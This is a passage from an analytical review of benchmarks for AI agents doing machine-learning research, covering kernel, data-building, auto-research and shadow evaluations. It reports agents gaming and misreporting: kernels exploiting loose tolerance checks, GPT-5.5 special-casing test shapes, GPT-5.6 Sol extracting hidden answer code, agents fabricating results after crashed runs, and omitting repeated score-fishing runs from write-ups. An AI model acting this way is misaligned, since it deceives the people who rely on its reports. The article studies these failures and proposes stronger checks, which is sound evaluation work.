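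| Agent | First tested version | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

These models date from around the start of 2026, and each agent had only three tests per task, so the scores probably understate what current agents could do. Even so, the best agents beat the human methods in some areas. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 on optimisation and theory, compared with 41.3 for the human methods.

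To keep the tasks affordable, Lyu and colleagues shrank some of the original experiments. They accepted a smaller version only if the known human methods kept their published ranking. This is a sensible safeguard against reversals like the one between datasets A and B, but it checks only existing methods. A new method from an agent could still do well at the small size and badly at a larger one. The tasks on training language models from scratch use models with 345 million parameters, so a high score on them still comes from a small run.

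For most models, further attempts narrowed the gap between familiar settings and one unusual setting, which suggests that the agents were finding methods that generalise. But when the researchers hid one of three settings and let automated search or further training optimise for the other two, scores on the hidden setting fell while scores on the visible ones held steady or rose. An evaluator who looked only at the visible settings would have predicted an improvement.

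In most of the benchmark, the researchers decide which small experiments to run, but on five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let the agents decide. Normally an agent could test three full-size models. In this version, it could use the compute for two of those tests to run up to 20 smaller ones, choosing among four model sizes and setting the amount of training text. Four of the five agents did worse when given this choice, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used much of its budget. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget.

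Five tasks are a small sample, but this result is more directly relevant to whole projects than any other here. The mathematics team's agent would have to decide how small its proxy runs can be, how many to do and when to trust their results. A component test that gives the agent the right experiment doesn't measure how well it makes these decisions.

### Agents that build the training data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the second stage of the mathematics project more closely. An agent receives a base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and has to raise its score on a target test by writing or collecting training examples. The agent may choose the sources, filters, difficulty and mixture of the data, and adjust a short list of training settings, but it can't change the training code, the serving software or the evaluation. After each attempt, it sees how the newly trained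 model did and may try again, for up to 16 hours and $500 of training.

Four agents worked on six tests. Three of the tests are versions of SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, and the other three cover command-line work, graduate-level science (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME).

| Test | Base model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
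| SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 46% | 35% | 33% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% | 56% | 52% | 65% | 64% |
| AIME 2026 | 30% | 41% | 49% | 53% | 33% |

The agents beat the base model in 20 of 24 cases, and all four raised the mathematics score. This is good evidence that agents can build useful training data when the rest of the training setup works. They were less reliable at learning from results. In 14 of the 24 cases, a later attempt beat the first. But of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended on a worse one and five matched it. An agent can avoid ending with a worse model by keeping its best one, as most did here, but the later attempts still take time and money.

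The rankings suggest that an agent's success on one task may not predict its success on a similar one. A different agent scored highest on each version of SWE-bench. The rank correlation across the four agents is −0.8 both between Verified and Multilingual and between Verified and Pro. With four agents, one run each and 100 problems per test, chance could produce figures like these. Scores also depended heavily on the setting for how long a model reasons. Sonnet 5 scored 35% on Verified at high effort and 52% at maximum effort, a larger gap than that between the best and worst agents in the table.

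Meng and colleagues did not check whether the agents' datasets would also improve a larger model. Their closest test was an exploratory trial in which an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself, a capable model that had already gone through instruction training. The original model scored 33% on SWE-bench Pro. The agent's attempts rose from 8% to 21% as it fixed its own mistakes, but none matched the original score.

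The low scores may not all be due to bad data. In one attempt, the agent trained the model for a single step on one tiny example, which should have left it almost unchanged, but the model then scored 22%. Chance and a fault in the training or serving software could each explain some of the gap to 33%.

### Test problems in the training data

The agents in *RSIBench-Data* are not allowed to train on the test problems or their answers. In *Athanor* (2026), where agents turn a base model into one that follows instructions, the developers go further and remove test items from the data before supplying it. With this data, the agents produced a model that matched the version tuned by the base model's maker.

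In a whole project, the agent itself would have to remove the test problems from the training data, and a mistake would not show up until much later, if at all. Suppose the mathematics model can solve 20% of unseen problems of a certain kind, but 15 of the 100 test problems are in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will solve those 15 and about 17 of the remaining 85, for a score of 32%. A better model, trained on a clean dataset and able to solve 25% of unseen problems, would score lower.

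When test problems leak into the training data, the evaluation becomes unreliable and will mislead the agent about its data. Each further round of improvement may then favour datasets with more leaked problems. A separate test of data cleaning could check for leaks, but its designers would have to either tell the agent which test problems matter or measure whether it asks without being prompted.

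### From successful proxy runs to capable agents

Companies use proxy runs to choose data and settings, and they keep producing better models, which suggests that proxy runs can work. Agents can also find improvements that carry over to larger models. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, they cut the training time of a larger, though still fairly small, model by about 11%.

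The reply is right that small runs contain a lot of information about large ones. But companies have succeeded by combining proxy runs with the work of experienced engineers, who choose the sizes, tune the settings, notice odd results and usually try the winner at an intermediate size before committing to the full run. The companies' record supports an inference about agents only if the agent does this work itself, or if the project will still have people to do it. *MLS-Bench* suggests that agents in early 2026 were weak at choosing experiments.

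If one agent's method beats another's by a wide margin at several sizes, with settings tuned for each method, there is good reason to expect it to win at a somewhat larger size. A narrow win in one small run is much weaker evidence. Predicting how good the large model will be, rather than which method will win, also requires fitting a curve to the results and checking it against a larger run.

Results from Anthropic's own models show that whether a method carries over depends heavily on how closely the experiment resembles its eventual use. Nine copies of Claude outperformed human researchers on an alignment task, reaching a near-perfect score in five days, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But when Anthropic tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

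In a later experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a large model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent worked directly on the large model, so its solution depended much less on results carrying over from small experiments. People had also already defined the score it was trying to improve, and a high score is useful only if the evaluation measures the right thing.

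## Evaluation: whether a score reflects real success

A benchmark evaluates the agent, and the Measurement premise is that the resulting score reflects real success. In a whole project, the agent also has to evaluate its own results, for example by testing a new checkpoint and deciding whether a two-point gain is real or due to chance.

Component tasks usually don't test this second skill because they provide the scoring method. But in the mathematics project, the agent might have to write the program that marks the model's answers, with nobody checking whether it marks them correctly.

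### How a kernel can pass by returning zeros

Computers round numbers, so two correct kernels rarely produce identical outputs. KernelBench therefore allows small differences. If y is a number in PyTorch's output, ŷ is the corresponding number from the new kernel and τ is the tolerance, every pair of numbers has to satisfy

$$|y-\hat{y}| \le \tau + \tau\,|\hat{y}|$$

With 16-bit numbers, τ is 0.01. If a kernel returns zero everywhere, ŷ is 0 and the condition becomes |y| ≤ 0.01, so the kernel passes any task whose correct outputs all fall within that range. Agarwal and colleagues found four such tasks among the 60 single-operation tasks they examined. With 32-bit numbers, the tolerance is stricter and the kernel passes two tasks.

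One of the four tasks is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the tolerance. One generated kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output but still passed, with a measured speed-up of 283×. The researchers investigated it only because the GPU's memory is too slow to allow that speed-up.

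Another false result was harder to spot because it looked reasonable. A kernel with a speed-up of 1.741× split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but every number was below the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues treated this as their best result for two days. KernelBench's check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none.

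The effect of such an error depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. Suppose 59 kernels run at PyTorch's speed and one more is wrongly credited with a 283× speed-up. The arithmetic mean speed-up is then 5.7×, the geometric mean is 1.10× and the median is still 1×.

A check can avoid this flaw by dividing the total error by the size of the correct output. An output of zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct numbers are. For softmax, the evaluator can also check that each row adds up to 1. Either check would have caught both kernels.

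Agarwal and colleagues also made mistakes that hid real successes. They once gave PyTorch's version and the new version different random weights, which made three correct kernels appear wrong by 140%. Another time, a timing program they had written let the GPU slow down between trials, and they withdrew a real speed-up. Running a kernel they knew was good through the whole evaluation exposed four of their ten measurement errors.

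### A stricter version of the same benchmark

*KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers at Meta and Stanford, shows how far a score can fall when evaluators tighten the rules. GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.43× the speed of PyTorch under the standard rules and 0.88× under the stricter ones. Under the stricter rules, none of the seven models tested averaged more than 1× at any of the three difficulty levels.

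The researchers made two changes. One was to turn on a PyTorch setting that sends 32-bit matrix multiplications to Tensor Cores, the part of the GPU built for that work, with negligible loss of accuracy. This made PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems. Under the old rules, a model could be credited with a large speed-up just for using Tensor Cores, which PyTorch had been set not to use.

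They also added hidden tests. The standard check uses only random inputs between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 exploited this on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its kernel returned the input unchanged whenever the input had the same dimensions as in the test, for a reported speed-up of 374×. The hidden tests multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel that fails on any version counts as incorrect.

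| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 1.37× | 1.67× |
| One change | 1.17× (hidden tests) | 0.88× (faster baseline) |
| Both changes | 0.90× | 0.85× |

On chains of operations, almost all of the drop in scores came from using a fairer baseline, so most of the inflation there was not due to cheating. Shortcuts mattered more on single operations, which are easier to fake.

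The 0.88× figure also depends on the evaluators' choices. When they switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on chains of operations. Each model wrote its kernels without seeing errors or timings, although the evaluators kept the fastest correct one of five attempts. An agent that could test and revise its work would probably do better.

### One agent with three time horizons

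METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem with the 50% time horizon, a measure that forecasters use widely. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and Ord calls it a half-life.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

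The last column below applies Ord's original formula to a project that would take a person 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a 40-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 9% |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 68% |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 90% |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

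How to score cheating depends on what the score is meant to predict. A company that wants to know how often Sol would finish a project unsupervised should probably count cheating as failure, because Sol can't steal the answer to a project when nobody knows it yet. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should worry more about underestimating the model. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

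### Agents that judge their own experiments

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the second role of evaluation more directly. It gave agents open-ended research topics from machine-learning workshops. Two language models scored each stage from 1 to 10, then scored papers from agents that had carried out the whole project. The agents are now old, but comparing stages with whole papers is still unusual.

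| Overall score | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 8.11 | 8.08 | 7.96 |
| Proposal | 8.17 | 8.16 | 8.04 |
| Paper written from supplied results | 5.90 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| Whole project | 3.95 | 3.75 | 4.70 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the three models on ideas and proposals but highest on whole projects. With ten projects per model and widely varying scores, this could be chance. The fall in scores from about 8 to about 4 is also hard to interpret because the judges used different criteria for each stage. The clearest problem was in the experiments, which Claude Code ran for all three models. In eight of the ten experiments the researchers examined separately, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data.

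Chen and colleagues traced this to crashed runs. The agent generated simulated results to replace the missing ones and continued, even when it was instructed not to invent anything. A component test of writing would not penalise this, because the agent receives a set of results and only has to describe them well.

Expert human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught results that looked implausible, such as a random method scoring 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The language-model judges could also inspect the code, and they found more of the fabricated results. Chen and colleagues report that the judges' scores differed from the reviewers' scores about as much as the reviewers' scores differed from each other. This gives some support for using such judges, but agreement with the reviewers is a weak standard because they missed some of the fabricated results.

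Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, made a larger comparison with newer agents. In their test, ResearchArena, three agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics. In each attempt, the agent chose an idea, ran the experiments, wrote a paper and revised its work. An automatic reviewer then scored the 117 papers from the text alone. In a separate review, the three agents scored every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and the researchers inspected the same files.

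| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned work missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An automatic reviewer that read only the text scored Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission (5.42) to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the same reviewer gave accepted human papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, while human reviewers had separated those papers by 1.52 points. Reviewers with access to the files scored all three agents lower, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. Some of the drop may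 come from the change of reviewers, since the same reviewer did not score each paper both with and without the files.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the experiments failed:

- **Fabricated results.** The paper reports numbers that differ from the output files, or describes components and settings that the code does not use. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with existing methods that it had never run.
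- **Underpowered experiments.** The agent draws a conclusion from too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run of a method whose results vary by chance.
- **Plan/execution mismatch.** The agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a comparison or a test of which component matters.

Running an underpowered experiment is a different failure from fabricating results, because the agent may report everything honestly and still misjudge how much its results show. Codex rarely misreported results, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence. When the researchers gave Codex more powerful GPUs for some topics, its score did not improve (4.26, compared with 4.51 before), which suggests that the design of its experiments limited its performance.

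Misreporting also affects predictions of how agents rank, because some agents do it far more than others. Kimi Code's rate of mismatched papers was about 15 times that of Codex, so an evaluator who believed every reported number would favour the agents that misreport most.

### When later stages use the wrong score

A false pass on a component test changes one entry in an average, but in a workflow the agent's next stage builds on the faulty result. If the mathematics team installed the softmax kernel that writes 0.3% of its output, the language model's calculations would be wrong from then on. Losing the promised speed-up would matter little, because improving kernels of this kind can save only a small share of the model's running time.

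That error would probably show up quickly as nonsense in the model's answers. Errors that leave the output looking normal can do more damage. Suppose the agent writes a program to check worked solutions and uses it to decide which ones to put in the training data. The program accepts every correct solution and, by mistake, 10% of the wrong ones. These calculations use invented success rates for 1,000 generated solutions:

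| Solutions that are correct | Correct ones kept | Wrong ones kept | Share of the dataset that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 29% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 66% |

The same checker produces a much worse dataset on harder problems, because there are more wrong solutions for it to accept. If the agent also uses the checker to compare proxy runs and grade the final model, the model may learn the kinds of mistakes that the checker misses and be marked correct when it makes them, and no stage would reveal the problem.

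The more setups an agent tries in search of the best score, the more likely it is to find a falsely high one. If one training setup in 100 triggers a bug that inflates its score, an agent that tries five setups has about a 5% chance of finding such a setup, while an agent that tries 200 has an 87% chance. Either agent will pick such a setup if it finds one, because it appears to be the best. Random variation between training runs can also produce a misleadingly high score, and some agents have repeated runs to take advantage of this.

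### What better checks can repair

Evaluators have a good case that all these flaws are fixable and that both benchmarks and projects can include better checks. The correction for tiny outputs takes a few lines of code, and the hidden tests for KernelBench work on kernels that models have already written.

Hidden tests are good at catching solutions that work only on the visible inputs, but they catch only the kinds of failure that their designers thought of. After both changes in *KernelBench-Verified*, 453 kernels still appeared to be faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each, and the researchers examined only the six kernels that both models flagged. They judged four to be real shortcuts but may have missed others among the rest. The four shortcuts disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and dimensions from the instructions and regenerated those kernels.

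The researchers also warn that a model could learn to anticipate a fixed set of hidden tests. If it can revise its kernel after it is told which test failed, it could change the kernel to pass that test without fixing the mistake. An agent working on a long project has many chances to do this if it can see the result of every evaluation.

Independently re-running an agent's code will usually expose invented results, and repeating a run with new random starting points shows whether a gain was luck. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Careful verification showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

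*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. It compares the numbers from an agent's actual runs with a target fixed in advance, so a well-written report is not enough. It also cites a benchmark where an automated reviewer accepted ten papers written by agents. Human reviewers then assessed the same ten papers, and in 59% of their reviews, they identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

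Re-running an experiment repeats any mistake in its design. If test problems have leaked into the mathematics model's training data, a second evaluation will give the same inflated score. Repeating a comparison on the same small dataset will not show whether the result holds on other datasets. Re-runs also use computing time, and a team rarely has enough to repeat its largest training run.

A company could also do the judging in the project by writing the final evaluation itself and keeping the test problems out of the agent's reach. This would prevent the agent from releasing a bad model because of a false score. It would not help the agent decide during the project whether a dataset is clean or a small gain is real, and a low final score would not show which of those decisions was wrong. Some work also has no agreed final score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,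 points out that people at work may disagree about whether someone has done a task well.

Recent evidence suggests that agents are still weak at designing evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The mathematics project is less demanding, since its agent mainly has to mark answers to problems that already have solutions.

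## Coordination: what whole research projects demand

An agent that did every stage of a project well, including evaluation, would still have to do the work between stages. The Completeness premise is that a workflow requires nothing beyond what its parts require. If the premise is false, an agent can score perfectly on component tests and still fail at whole projects, and more component tests would not reveal why.

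In the mathematics project, coordination calls for at least five abilities:

- Choosing a direction. The agent has to decide whether to work on the data, the training method or the size of the model before it knows which would help most.
- Dividing time and compute. The agent has to decide how much of its budget to spend on small experiments and how much to keep for the final run.
- Keeping decisions consistent. If the agent allows 3,000-word solutions in the dataset, it has to remember this weeks later when it sets the limit on the length of answers.
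- Tracing a late failure to an early mistake. A low final score could come from the data, the training run, the serving software or the program that marks the answers.
- Knowing when to stop. The agent has to judge whether another week of work would improve the model enough to be worth the cost.

Designers of component tasks make most of these decisions themselves and supply inputs that work. If an agent did badly because of faulty inputs, the designers would probably treat that as a bug in the test, even though noticing faulty inputs is part of the job in a real project.

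### An agent that never asks for a stage to be redone

An agent could score 100% on component tests and still have one weakness, that it never asks for an earlier stage to be redone. Such an agent would carry out every stage perfectly on request, building exactly the dataset that someone specifies and training the best possible model on whatever data it receives.

The agent's success on whole projects depends on how often its early decisions turn out to be wrong. For example, nobody can be sure that a set of textbooks contains enough hard problems until a model has trained on them. Suppose the mathematics project involves ten such decisions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that ruins the result. The agent succeeds only if all ten are right, which happens in about 35% of projects (0.9¹⁰).

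Another agent succeeds at each of the four stages only 97% of the time, but it notices and corrects 80% of its wrong decisions. Each decision then has a 2% chance of ruining the project, and the agent completes 0.97⁴ × 0.98¹⁰, or 72%, of its projects. It would rank below the perfect agent on component tests, although it finishes twice as many projects.

The ranking depends on the invented error rate. If each early decision had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the perfect agent would complete 90% of projects and the other agent would complete 87%. Coordination therefore matters most when people can't tell in advance which decisions are right, as is usual in research.

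### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

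They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data, such as TabPFN, becomes much less accurate on new data whose correct answers nobody knows yet. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had $3,000 of model use, separate credit for GPUs and full access to the web.

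The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress the authors. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. These agents would probably have scored well on separate tests of forming hypotheses and running experiments.

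Many of the failures match the five abilities. The table includes a repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

| Ability | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
| Dividing time and compute | The Opus agents used about 35% to 40% of their model budgets, while Sol spent all of its budget in just over two of the six days |
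| Keeping decisions consistent | Both Opus papers broke the page limit in the agents' instructions |
| Tracing a failure back | The Opus agent on TabPFN rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new one in the more than 100 hours that remained |
| Knowing when to stop | One Opus agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again |

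Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They rarely started again with a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, though they could have.

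*FARBench* (2026), an anonymous benchmark paper under review, reports a similar mistake in about 30% of episodes. After a poor result, the agent kept editing the same part of its solution, such as the data pipeline, when it should have reconsidered that part altogether.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also gave up on ideas too quickly. They tested their hypotheses on small or synthetic datasets and dropped them after a negative result. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect 40% of the time and produce a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the idea still has a 39% chance of being right. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, that chance would be about 10%. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so these early rejections left them with the least interesting ones.

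Some of the failures did not involve coordination. The authors criticised hand-picked examples, unclear writing, and a claim that no such signal exists, based on only a few that had failed. A component test of experimental design or scientific writing could have exposed these weaknesses. The shadow evaluations therefore count against Completeness, but they also suggest that existing component tests leave out some parts of the work that could be tested alone.

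### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The graders had also already answered the question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The researchers published the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

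OpenClaw may have hurt the agents' performance. A bug in the software forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. But Sol made many of the same mistakes in the repeat run, which used Codex instead, and this suggests that OpenClaw was not their main cause. Sol did better than Opus in one respect, because it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while Opus had mostly created artificial shifts.

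The task also required a paper and did not let the agent report failure, so writing up a negative result may have been a sensible response.

The agents' rejections show that they fell short of a high standard, but it is unclear whether a human researcher would have met it in six days under the same limits. The original authors worked for months, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. Lack of time does not convincingly explain the Opus agents' results, though, because they stopped early with most of their model budgets unspent.

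### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a measurable goal instead of expert reviewers in its test, InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a method of further training that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

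On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

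This is partly a measurement problem, but the repeated runs also took up limited GPU-hours that the agents could have used to test another idea. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable inflation in the shadow evaluations. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error before it reached the final paper.

### When the agent already has the idea

Lacking a good idea does not seem to be the only reason agents failed at InnovationEval. The training data of newer models probably included the SDPO paper, and in a separate trial Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but Owen and Bye report that none of these models matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but did not credit the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned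 it after several negative experiments.

So at least part of the difficulty is in carrying out an idea. This agrees with the ResearchGym result, in which hints about the missing method helped agents complete more sub-tasks but didn't help them beat the existing methods. Coming up with the idea may also be hard, since Astra, which knew the method, did better than the models that had to invent one. But Astra is also a stronger model, so knowing the paper may not explain all of its lead.

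Carrying out an idea requires writing code and judging why a run went badly. When a run of SDPO scores badly, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug, or the settings may not suit the model. Fable 5.1 had good reason to suspect the code or the settings, because the method had worked for the people who published it. A separate coding test with a reference answer would not require this judgement, because the agent would know that a correct solution exists and would learn from the test whether it had found one.

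People also often struggle to reproduce published results, because papers leave out details of the settings. An engineer with the SDPO paper and 3,000 GPU-hours might fall short too. InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so the 15% figure is not a general rate at which agents can replace researchers.

### Projects in which the agent must measure its own progress

SDPO came with a score to improve, but a researcher often has to decide what to measure. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark of the same name that the startup Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026. It contains 25 open problems in machine learning, including reinforcement learning and training a language model without backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how each parameter should change. An agent has 12 hours, powerful GPUs, and collections of papers and datasets. It can't see how the benchmark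 will score its final method, so it has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them.

None of the five models tested on FrontierML reached its high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalised score, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These results look weak beside medal rates near 70% on MLE-bench, but the two tests set different standards. A low FrontierML score also does not show whether an agent invented a weak method or chose a misleading measure to optimise. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, which may help researchers tell these two failures apart.

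*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), a larger study, tested nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied research directions from their own unpublished work and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met every condition. A further check found that 114 had integrity problems, most often claims of work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

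According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the agents often documented a problem without solving it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations added caveats. In 21 cases the agent narrowed the task without saying so. More time did not help. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per paper and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. However, Astra was also the automatic judge, and the scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Most of the papers covered subjects such as plasma physics and chemistry, so the study is indirect evidence about machine-learning projects.

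An evaluator can test some parts of coordination separately. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real biology projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best agents, Astra and Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A laboratory's decision is not always the best one, so an agent may lose marks for a good alternative. Still, the result suggests that tests of knowledge can overstate how well an agent will choose when nobody points out what matters.

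### Where agents carried a project through

Agents have also completed whole research projects with some success. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers without human-written starting code. Its developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop whose reviewers did not know which papers an AI had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. Another system, Zochi, produced a paper that the ACL 2025 conference accepted for its main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

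These results show that an agent can get from an idea to a paper that some reviewers find acceptable, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference, and peer review involves a lot of chance. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. If a mediocre paper had a 30% chance of passing, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of three such papers passed.

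*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, provides stronger evidence. In it, agents developed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

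The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so it is unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit the visible scores. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favours the agents because each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt to propose a method. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so choosing a direction apparently did not limit them here.

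### What a reliable score can replace

A natural explanation is that agents succeed when they can reliably score their attempts. This reduces the need for several coordination abilities. The agent can try several directions and keep the best one, rather than judge in advance which to pursue, and it can go back when the score falls. Without a reliable score, it may not know that anything is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research produced by agents could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

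The explanation does not fit every case, as a comparison of the five projects shows:

| Project | Could the agent measure success? | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
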